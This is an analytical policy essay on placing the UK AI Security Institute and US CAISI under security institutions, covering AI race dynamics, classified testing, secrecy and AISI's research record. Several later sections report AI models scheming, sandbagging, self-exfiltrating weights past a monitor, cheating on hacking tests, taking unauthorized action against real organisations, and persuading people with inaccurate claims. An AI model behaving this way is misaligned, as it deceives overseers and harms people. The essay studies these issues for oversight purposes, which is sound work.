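Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country that races to superintelligence may lose to its rival, provoke a war or lose control of its own AI. They expect a race to weaken safety practices and their regulation. They see signs of a race mentality in President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and in a 2024 proposal by a US commission on relations with China. The commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most intellectual tasks.

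Security framing can also weaken regulation when the government has no such programme. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security turn choices with several reasonable answers into questions of national survival. Companies make use of this, as when Amazon told the US government that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve economic and national security interests.

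Whether rivalry must end in a race depends on how each state values the possible outcomes. In the invented example below, higher numbers are better for the state that is choosing. A state that races while its rival holds back wins, which is worth 5 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it doesn't.

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when the winner is sure to keep control | 5 | 1 |
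| Race, when the winner has a 40% chance of losing control | 3 | 1 |

If the winner is sure to keep control of its AI, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Aschenbrenner described roughly this situation. With a 40% chance of losing control, winning is worth only 3 on average, less than the 4 that each state gets if both hold back. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. This is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the competition for superintelligence this way in *The Manhattan Trap* and conclude that cooperation is achievable.

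The example helps to explain why Clare and Deogin talked past each other. The way leaders talk about AI makes little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because the incentives favour racing anyway. But it can decide the outcome in a trust dilemma, because a government that keeps hearing that its enemy is set on dominance will put the chance of the enemy's restraint below 50%. The disagreement about treaties is therefore partly about how hard it is to keep control of advanced AI.

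Aschenbrenner replied to the charge of haste by arguing that a large lead gives a country time to work on safety. This holds only if the leading country knows it is ahead and is willing to slow down. Rendall and his co-authors point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so a government could have a comfortable lead and not believe it.

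The same difficulty counts against Deogin's hopes for a treaty. Rivals have accepted limits on missile defence, which is encouraging, but each side would find it harder to check that the other was not secretly training a powerful model. The great powers may not even mean the same thing by AI security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) argues that the United States, the European Union and China lack a "shared reference object", and that this causes failures of coordination more than any clash of values does.

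There may also be less of a race than American politicians suppose. Rendall and his colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality. Scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons, though *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that it could include an arms race in military applications. But as Deogin notes, a government that believes its survival depends on winning will race even without a real competitor.

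Neither AISI nor CAISI controls how fast AI is developed, so this mechanism affects them mainly through the instructions they receive. It affects CAISI more, because CAISI's 2025 remit included comparing American models with those of adversaries and resisting foreign regulation, while Kyle's announcements gave AISI no comparable task.

### Testers who want the capability

An agency that tests AI may also want to use it. The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. Suppose it finds that a new model can break into well-defended networks and hide its tracks, skills that would also make a misaligned model harder to stop. The staff who defend networks would want the developer to remove those skills, while the staff who spy would want a copy that still had them. The agency's advice might then depend on which group had more influence, and outsiders would have little chance of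 finding out.

The agency could satisfy both groups by recommending limits on public release and keeping the full version for itself. That would make misuse by criminals less likely, but it would reduce the risk of loss of control much less, because the most dangerous version would stay in use where few people could watch it.

Nuclear history gives this worry some support. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 paper that builds on Sears, attributes the survival of nuclear weapons partly to the Collingridge dilemma: when a technology is new, people disagree about the danger, and by the time they agree, institutions have grown up around it that make it hard to give up. President Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. People who want a weapon can also distort threat assessments.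 According to Deogin, the physicist Edward Teller, a champion of ever larger bombs, helped persuade American officials of false claims about Soviet capabilities during the "Star Wars" debates on missile defence.

Defenders of the national security framing can answer that an agency that relies on a tool has strong reason to control it. A spy service gains nothing from a hacking system that attacks targets it did not choose or exposes the operation. The service might demand better alignment than a company that sells chatbots. Governments also sometimes restrict weapons that their own armed forces want, as they did with missile defence.

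This answer works well for faults that show up in daily use. It is weaker for a model that behaves well until it gets more freedom, and for small risks that accumulate. A 1% annual chance of disaster becomes about a 40% chance over 50 years, but an agency with an operation under way may find the 1% risk worth taking in any one year. The nuclear comparison suggests that successive governments could all make the same choice.

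The conflict of interest is much more serious when a government has an intelligence agency do the testing itself. AISI and CAISI run no intelligence operations of their own, so they face the conflict mainly through partners such as the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

### The disagreement with civil society critics

Deogin hopes that governments will come to see advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and thinks that macrosecuritization, if it succeeded, would probably be safer in the long term than ordinary politics. Most civil society groups that object to a security remit would not choose this as the replacement. Khlaaf and Myers West blame warnings of such a threat for discrediting safety engineering.

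Hobson and Corry object more broadly that someone has to decide who counts as "humanity" and what protecting it requires, and they fear that a "global security elite" would do so in its own interest. States have justified wars and interventions in the name of humanity before, and have excluded some peoples from it altogether. They also warn that emergency measures could spread without limit once officials treat distant risks as urgent threats. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet.

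Sears had similar doubts. In a 2020 exchange, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and criticized his own work for "papering-over difference". Belfield published the exchange after Sears's death.

Hobson and Corry's objection is strong against the treaty Deogin imagines, under which the great powers would monitor each other closely and an implicit threat of force would make them comply. Intelligence agencies would presumably do much of the monitoring. The objection is weaker against testing models for misalignment, which needs no emergency powers. Deogin points out that most AI safety work so far, from technical standards to legal obligations, has been done without securitization.

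The two camps would also disagree about a remit like the one in Kyle's February 2025 letter to Parliament, which excluded bias but acknowledged risks from the models themselves. People who worry mainly about misalignment could accept it, but those who worry about discrimination could not.

They have more in common on secrecy. Deogin thinks the public takes the risks of advanced AI more seriously than governments have, and fears that AI companies would be harder to hold to account if decisions were moved out of public view. Charlie Harrison, who also replied to the essay, gave an example closer to the concerns of civil society groups. He argued that the securitization of the internet after the attacks of 11 September 2001 held back privacy regulation in the United States.

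## The view that security institutions are the right place for this work

The case for putting this work under security institutions comes mostly from people close to it, such as ministers, the head of MI5 and the AI companies whose models governments test. Because they have an interest in the arrangement, their reasons deserve more weight than their praise. Most of those reasons are practical. Some tests need secrets that only a state holds, and others need models too dangerous to keep in an ordinary office.

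### Secrets about weapons and attackers

Testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers about building a nuclear bomb requires knowing which answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote that this makes the risk hard for a private company to assess alone. In April 2024 the company began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

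NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about making weapons from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Neither side could show the other its real data, because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms.

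The classifier worked less well in real use. When events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, it wrongly flagged some of their conversations, and Anthropic needed a second system to recognize them as harmless. Real attempts to build a bomb are so rare that even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If 10 conversations in every million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every nine or ten real cases it catches. A trial with a few hundred prompts would probably miss an error rate that low.

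Heidy Khlaaf thinks the work on the nuclear classifier is security theatre, according to the AI Now Institute. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect. But even without secrets, a model might help a bomb-maker by collecting and explaining scattered public facts, and someone with classified knowledge is best placed to judge whether the result is dangerous. Anthropic's account gives the classifier's scores but not what the NNSA found in the models, so it doesn't show whether Khlaaf is right.

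Security services also know a lot about attackers. Ken McCallum said in October 2026 that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for 25 years but had found them hard to get, LBC reported. He worried that AI could help people with little skill obtain them. This is useful to an AI laboratory because it suggests measuring how much a model helps a novice. McCallum also presented MI5 as a sober judge of danger, saying that he had received reports of thousands of threats in 30 years and that neither he nor his organization was easy to alarm, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026).

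But all of that experience is with people. McCallum himself said that humans have no experience of an opponent that can out-think them, so MI5's judgement is least proven on misaligned AI.

The NNSA also contributed its knowledge without taking over a laboratory. The AI Security Institute similarly draws on outside expertise. It has hired specialists in biology, cybersecurity and the social sciences from companies and universities, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Security agencies' classified knowledge is a strong reason to include them in testing, but a weaker reason to put them in charge.

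### Secure facilities and models without safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, but these safeguards interfere with some tests. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether it is able to. This matters because someone who stole the model might be able to remove the safeguards. Testers therefore want a version without them, which they have to keep secure.

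In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked. With this access, government testers found one weakness so serious that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the flaw.

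Companies are presumably more willing to share with institutions that have guarded buildings and vetted staff. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed the NNSA's 2024 test of Claude 3 Sonnet was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. AISI gained experience of secret work by hiring Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director in 2025. In *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies.

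But CAISI and AISI were both civilian bodies when they received the unprotected models. Developers will evidently trust a civilian laboratory that has good security and government backing. They might even be warier of an intelligence agency that wanted to use the model for its own work.

Evaluators' access also depends on companies' goodwill. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that companies share their private models voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. It links short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Putting the testers in a security agency would not end the dependence unless the law also required companies to cooperate.

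The need for special facilities can also be an argument for keeping civilian and security work apart. In Lib Dem Voice's *The UK Government must rethink its AI R&D*, Christian de Vartavan, who runs a blockchain consultancy in London, objected to the government's decision to push the Alan Turing Institute, a research body for data science and AI, towards defence. He argued that defence AI needs infrastructure, clearances and procedures that a converted civilian institute lacks. He also thought the change had unsettled the staff and endangered research for the public, so he wanted a separate defence institute.

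### Why some tests have to stay secret

Publishing a test shows attackers what testers can detect. If the NNSA released its list of warning signs, someone planning a weapon would know which subjects to avoid or disguise. A published test on pathogens might also show which steps experts consider hardest.

Keeping a test secret also stops developers from training a model to pass it. Suppose a model helps with 30% of all dangerous requests, and a tester publishes 200 dangerous requests as a test. The developer could train the model to refuse those 200 and get a perfect score, while the model still helps with nearly 30% of the rest. Developers can do this without intending to cheat, because they train models on much of the internet, including published tests.

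Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming competition site and none of ten recent ones. This suggests that it had memorized the old answers. Even an unpublished test can leak, because a tester who sends questions to a company's servers gives the company a chance to record them, and they may end up in the next model's training data.

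A government that runs the model on its own secure computers could avoid such leaks, but the developer then has to trust the government with the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the problem of mutual privacy and argue that outside testing can't work well until both sides can protect their secrets.

Economic theory also gives some support for secrecy. Truong and colleagues review models in which one party sets a reward and another works to earn it. A developer that knows how much each part of a test counts can concentrate on the parts worth most. If the tester hides the weights, the developer may have to spread its effort across the test. But this result depends on the assumptions, and openness can be better when developers respond by actually improving their AI models.

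These arguments justify less secrecy than governments sometimes impose. Truong and colleagues would keep a test's content, such as its questions and answers, private but publish its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Cryptographers follow a similar rule, which allows a system's design to be public as long as the key stays secret.

NIST has long tested face recognition software in roughly this way. It withholds the test images from the companies, often even after a test ends, and publishes detailed reports of the results. NIST is a civilian agency, so a government can keep test material secret without involving an intelligence service.

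Federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified benchmarking process, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), and the Trump White House then kept its framework for voluntary testing from the public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government should classify details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But it sees no justification for hiding the evaluation criteria, and asks how people will know that a model has no major misalignment problems.

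According to the Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, a handful of large AI companies will learn the criteria. This weakens the argument about training to the test, because these companies have the most to gain from doing so. The criteria are less useful to them than the questions would be. But if the government can safely show the criteria to the companies it is testing, it needs another reason to hide them from everyone else.

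### Misalignment as a security matter

Most of these arguments fit misuse better than misalignment. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) tries to extend them to misalignment. US government guidance already asks for AI systems that are reliable (they behave as intended) and governable (people can control them and switch them off). Apollo argues that a scheming model, which pursues misaligned goals while hiding its aims or abilities, can lack both qualities. Such a model in an intelligence agency might misrepresent facts to analysts, leak confidential data or blackmail officials to avoid a shutdown.

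Apollo wants defence and intelligence bodies to run two sets of tests. Scheming evaluations would look for behaviour such as a model disabling oversight, underperforming on purpose or trying to copy itself elsewhere. Because these tests can miss scheming, control evaluations would then check whether operators could still contain a model whose scheming had gone undetected.

An agency would start a model on low-stakes work with unclassified information, then gradually give it more sensitive work. If something worrying happened, the agency would send the model back for further examination. Agencies would also decide in advance what results they expected, and write acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes. This partly answers Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that AI testers have no agreed thresholds.

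Apollo researches scheming and how to test for it, so it stands to gain if agencies take its advice. Its proposals also concern models the government uses, whereas most people depend on models sold to the public.

The case for placing this work in security institutions grew stronger in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own) entered outside organizations' computer systems without authorization. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three such incidents involving its own models. Like the Australian intrusion, these were security breaches even if no person intended them.

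#### Ken McCallum's two speeches

MI5 had taken up the subject before these incidents. McCallum discussed AI last in his annual speech of October 2025, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China (MI5, 2025). He gave a few short paragraphs to autonomous systems that might escape human control, and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". But he said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" and that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. His remarks partly answer the worry that security officials will wait for signs of hostile intent.

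A year later, according to LBC, McCallum gave more weight to AI's potential to change the danger from biological weapons than to any other misuse, but he also saw risks posed by AI itself, which he called "the alignment problem", the researchers' own term. He said it deserved the serious attention it was getting, "including in MI5".

People in Parliament and government listen to McCallum, the head of MI5. A House of Lords Library briefing cites his 2025 speech when it introduces loss of control, though it notes that the likelihood and impact of such a loss are uncertain. In October 2026 McCallum and the heads of Britain's two other main intelligence agencies briefed the Cabinet in a routine review of threats, held about once a year. McCallum told ministers that AI was the most important thing for them to think about, according to *الاستخبارات البريطانية*, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's summary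 of a report in The Times.

However, an agency can discuss a risk in a speech without assigning staff or research to it. McCallum gave no figures in 2025 for the people or money that MI5 devotes to alignment, and LBC's account of the 2026 speech contains none. The figures he did give show how many other threats compete for those resources. In 2025 he reported a 35% rise in the number of people under investigation for activity on behalf of foreign states, and more than 20 potentially lethal plots backed by Iran. Rediff reported that by 2026 the caseload from hostile states had quadrupled in ten years, and that MI5 was spending more of its resources on them than at any time during the Cold War. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reported that the police and MI5 were also dealing with a stream of Iran-linked cases that had produced more than 50 arrests in a year.

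MI5 has had to cut back even its counter-terrorism work to deal with rogue states. *MI5 forced to 'pare back' counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024) quotes McCallum, the agency's head, on its "finite" resources and the "uncomfortable choices" they forced on it. MI5 may therefore not spare many people for a danger that he still describes as potential. UA.News reported that MI5 has at least created an AI centre, its third assessment centre after those for terrorism and state threats. But the centre's job is to assess and rank risks, which doesn't require laboratory research on how to align a model.

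### Budgets and political support

Supporters also expect a security body to survive elections, since few politicians want to be seen cutting national security. AISI and CAISI have both outlasted the governments that founded them.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed CAISI as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson saw this as a sign of support from both parties, industry and the public, and approved of CAISI's attention to risks in domestic as well as foreign models. MacKenzie adds that NIST began evaluating frontier AI during Trump's first term, which presumably made it easier for his second administration to treat the work as its own.

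On this view, the new name was a minor concession that kept the testers in their jobs. NIST's May 2026 announcement partly supports Carson. CAISI's agreements with developers built on earlier partnerships, but CAISI and the companies had renegotiated the terms to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

CAISI has survived, but its small budget and lack of a permanent leader were still problems in November 2026. Carson himself said that lawmakers still had to give it enough resources and authority.

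AISI is much better off, but its security remit doesn't explain why it survived the change of government in July 2024, because Peter Kyle didn't rename it until seven months later. The remit may have helped it win money since then, but the incidents of 2026 may have helped too. The Cato Institute suggests a different way to make testing last: Congress could pass a law that would stay in force when administrations change.

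### The gain from a narrow remit

When Kyle renamed AISI, the UK government promised that its focus would be "clearer than ever". A small institute can easily take on too much. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes biologists, secure facilities and a lot of preparation, and the testers have to start again when models become too capable for the test. If the same institute also studied bias, jobs and the environment, it would need more money or have to move people off weapons testing.

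A narrow remit can also make an institute easier to judge. If its task is to warn ministers about dangerous capabilities, and criminals use a model in a way the institute had called unlikely, ministers know whom to question. An institute responsible for every effect of AI could answer criticism of a similar mistake by pointing to good work on something else.

Officials have to leave some dangers out, and they may prefer to focus on the ones they can count. A tester can report how many simulated cyberattacks a model completed, but a gradual loss of privacy is harder to score.

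Kyle's claim that focus has improved is also hard to reconcile with his claim of continuity, made the same day. The new remit could have freed staff to work on weapons or cyberattacks only if they stopped doing something else, and dropping work on bias would have freed very little time if AISI had never done much of it. The remit might still help by discouraging later ministers from adding new tasks. Any larger gain should show up as a difference between AISI's research before and after February 2025.

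## Whether the UK institute's research narrowed after its renaming

Kyle promised that AISI's focus would become clearer, while his critics feared it would become narrower. Either would mean that its research changed after February 2025. Outsiders can roughly check whether it did, because AISI described its research areas several times before the renaming and again afterwards, and it keeps a public list of its posts.

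### Research areas before and after

A year before the renaming, AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) named four areas for testing: misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Within misuse, staff concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. The work on autonomous systems covered models that might copy themselves, deceive people or build more capable models. Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford University, had joined to lead the societal impacts work.

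The four headings were the same in October 2024, but by then the societal impacts team had also begun to consider crime and "social destabilisation", according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute was therefore already considering criminal misuse when Kyle announced a team for it less than four months later.

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* came out in May 2025, three months after the renaming. It lists six kinds of risk, two teams that improve testing methods, and three teams that work on solutions. The table matches these with the earlier areas but leaves out the two methods teams.

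| Before the renaming | May 2025 agenda | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber misuse | Kept |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Dual-use science | New name, no details published |
| Crime, within societal impacts | Criminal misuse | Now has its own team |
| Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | Kept, with two teams on solutions |
| Safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Kept |
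| Effects on people's beliefs and wellbeing, within societal impacts | Human influence | New name |
| Wider effects on society, within societal impacts | Societal resilience | Described as new for 2025 |
| Bias, within societal impacts | None | No successor |

The later list is longer than the earlier one, which is evidence against both the general narrowing that critics expected and the focus that the government promised. AISI did not obviously give up much to concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks.

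The agenda also gives two versions of AISI's test for choosing subjects. One gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security, while the other uses "and" instead of "or". The difference matters a lot for societal harms. A market crash caused by AI agents trading with each other would be severe and widespread even with no enemy involved, so it would easily meet the first version but would meet the second only if national security were read broadly. The agenda includes market instability and people's overreliance on AI, so AISI seems to apply the first version in practice and to accept harms without an attacker if they are severe enough.

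### What AISI has published

AISI's *Blog* lists 97 posts from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The count below covers the 12 months before the renaming, the 12 months after it, and the eight and a half months after that. Each post counts once, under the main subject of its title and one-line description. Posts about testing tools, partnerships, staff or several subjects at once go in the last category. The list gives no date for 27 of the posts, but it is chronological, so the dated posts around them show which period they belong to.

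| Main subject | 14 Feb 2024 to 13 Feb 2025 | 14 Feb 2025 to 13 Feb 2026 | 14 Feb to 26 Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, including cyberattack and cyber defence | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Misalignment and loss of control | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Methods, partnerships and general | 17 | 14 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 39 |

In the first year after the renaming, AISI published more on all three kinds of risk, including effects on people and society. In 2026, the share on people and society fell to three of the 27 posts on a single kind of risk, from five of 19 the year before. The figures for the first period are too small to support a percentage.

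Someone else would sort a few of these posts differently. For example, a July 2025 post on how AI will enable crime counts here as misuse, although the AI Security Institute records that it came from the Societal Resilience team. But many posts would have to be re-sorted to reverse the 2026 pattern. That pattern may also have a cause other than the institute's remit. AI models became much better at hacking in 2026, and several of the posts report tests of particular new models, which the institute would presumably have run even if it were still called the AI Safety Institute.

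A count of blog posts doesn't measure how staff spent their time. A post announcing a partnership counts as much as one reporting a year of research, and the count leaves out academic papers that AISI did not write about on its blog. AISI also grew from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 technical staff, so it could publish more on a subject while devoting a smaller share of staff time to that subject.

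Unpublished work is a bigger problem, because leaving it out probably makes the count from the blog understate how much of AISI's work concerns security. Secret research is more likely to be about weapons than about chatbots that flatter their users. The 2025 agenda says that AISI cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives, and it gives no details on dual-use science. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 found that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies.

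### Misalignment

The record clearly contradicts the critics on misalignment. Within a month of the renaming, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out research on both misuse and loss of control.

The agenda two months later described 50 tasks the Autonomous Systems team had built to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model tries to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) while doing a legitimate job, and another AI system watches for signs of theft. The team also planned tests for sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. A model might recognize that it is being tested, behave well until a date by which testing should be over, or misbehave so rarely that testers miss it. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has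 only about a 10% chance of catching it.

These tests treat the model as a possible threat, as one would expect from a security body. But AISI also has an alignment team that works on the design of models, and its research is hard to explain as a search for adversaries. The team assumes that nobody knows a reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable AI system from getting round its safeguards, so it wants to know how to build systems that don't try. It began with honesty, reasoning that people could use an honest system to help with the rest of the problem without fearing that it would sabotage their research.

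One approach is debate, which AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and others proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. But a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need an impractically long time to find the flaw. AISI's researchers hope to solve this problem and then prove that a model will be honest if its training runs to completion in a precise mathematical sense. They would still need experiments to show that real training gets that far. This research is long-term and may fail, so the government's decision to fund it suggests that interest in misalignment has not disappeared.

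The Alignment Project, AISI's fund for outside researchers, is the clearest financial evidence. In February 2026 AISI announced the fund's first 60 projects, and new partners brought total funding to £27 million. The British government did not pay all of this, but it is still a large sum next to AISI's own budget, which AISI's *About* gives as £66 million a year. The two figures may not cover the same length of time.

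AISI's *Our priority research areas* requires applicants to look for ways either to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security" or to design systems that never attempt such actions. Research on design is evidently still eligible despite the security wording. AISI also has a control team, which studies how to contain models that may be misaligned.

AISI's findings in 2026 also weaken the worry that a laboratory built to test for misuse will miss misalignment. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. It later disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In October it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a software supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on.

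AISI set up these tests to measure how well models could hack, but they also revealed something about what models do without being asked. Hacking tests can reveal this because a capable agent needs some freedom to complete a long task, and it can misuse that freedom. They don't replace dedicated alignment tests, since a model could behave well in a hacking exercise and badly elsewhere. The incident also reflects poorly on AISI's containment, and by October AISI was reporting on security changes to its testing and the work that remained.

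#### The letter of November 2026

In November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about loss of control. Burnham read passages from the letter to MPs on 30 November, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. AISI told him that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly, that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up. It did not know how far the process would go, or whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. It concluded that on the current course capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that the harm could be significant.

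AISI said it was "highly uncertain" about this, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* also reports. The letter is therefore weak evidence that people will lose control of AI, but better evidence of what AISI's leaders think the prime minister should worry about. Burnham received it at the time of a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed the attackers had carried out with AI tools. The attack would have been an obvious occasion for a security institute to write about hackers, but the passages he read out were about oversight.

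Burnham chose those passages, and a letter, like a speech by the head of MI5, can raise a subject that few staff study. But AISI had researched this subject, publishing a report in May 2026 on how well people can currently oversee AI systems, whether oversight will hold up as the systems become more capable, and how it might degrade.

This evidence shows that AISI's work on misalignment continued after the renaming and has since grown, but not that the renaming helped. Concern about misalignment grew among AI companies and in the press during the same period, and AISI might have expanded the work faster under its old name.

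### Persuasion and other effects on people

Societal harms are a more mixed case, because AISI kept some of this work and dropped other parts. Its research on persuasion is the best evidence that it still studies effects on ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Five of the eight authors work at AISI, including Summerfield, who joined in 2024 to lead the societal impacts work. Three of the five also have posts at Oxford.

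The researchers ran four experiments, whose plans they registered in advance, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group.

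| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters were well placed to win. They included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and showing them what it would have written at each point in their old conversations.

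AI seems to win by producing more information. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

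In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly faded when the researchers went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid studies, and few voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy without being paid. The danger to public debate is therefore smaller than the headline result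 suggests, unless people talk to persuasive AI often.

Hackenburg and colleagues worry about harms that can occur without any crime, such as AI companies gaining influence over public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Critics of the renaming would recognize this concern. But the researchers also mention scams, disinformation, and misaligned models that might persuade their auditors. The 2025 agenda also links persuasion to security, describing a model's ability to deceive people as "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". Persuasion research therefore has a place in a security institute, and its survival is weak evidence of whether the institute still studies societal harms unrelated to security.

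Some of AISI's other work has a weaker link to security. In September 2025 AISI published a large study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found in 2025 that in real-world settings AI may not increase belief in misinformation any more than searching the internet does, and that a substantial minority of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social contact. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of AI at work that measured productivity gains but not the effects on inequality and jobs that worried Michael Birtwistle.

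The Societal Resilience team has the broadest remit. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, from July 2025, gives it four priorities:

- Overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid.
- Emotional dependence on AI companions, especially among young and vulnerable people.
- Fraud and other crime.
- Instability in financial markets.

The team wants to monitor four priority areas: fraud and crime, AI's effects on information, its effects on the labour market, and its use in education, healthcare and justice. Only fraud and crime always involve an offender. The team chose these areas because current or near-term AI could cause serious harm in them and it thought it could track and reduce that harm.

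Going by the published figures, outside research on these subjects gets much less money than alignment does. Before the renaming, AISI invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 on "systemic" AI safety, meaning the safety of the settings in which people use AI. It continued with the grants after the renaming and announced 20 awards in April 2025. At the advertised maximum, these would total £4 million, compared with the Alignment Project's £27 million. The true gap is smaller, because AISI's Challenge Fund also pays for work on the Societal Resilience team's four priorities.

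### Bias and discrimination

AISI studied bias at the start and described its results in February 2024. Staff first repeated an earlier experiment on image generators, using newer models. The pictures had improved, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

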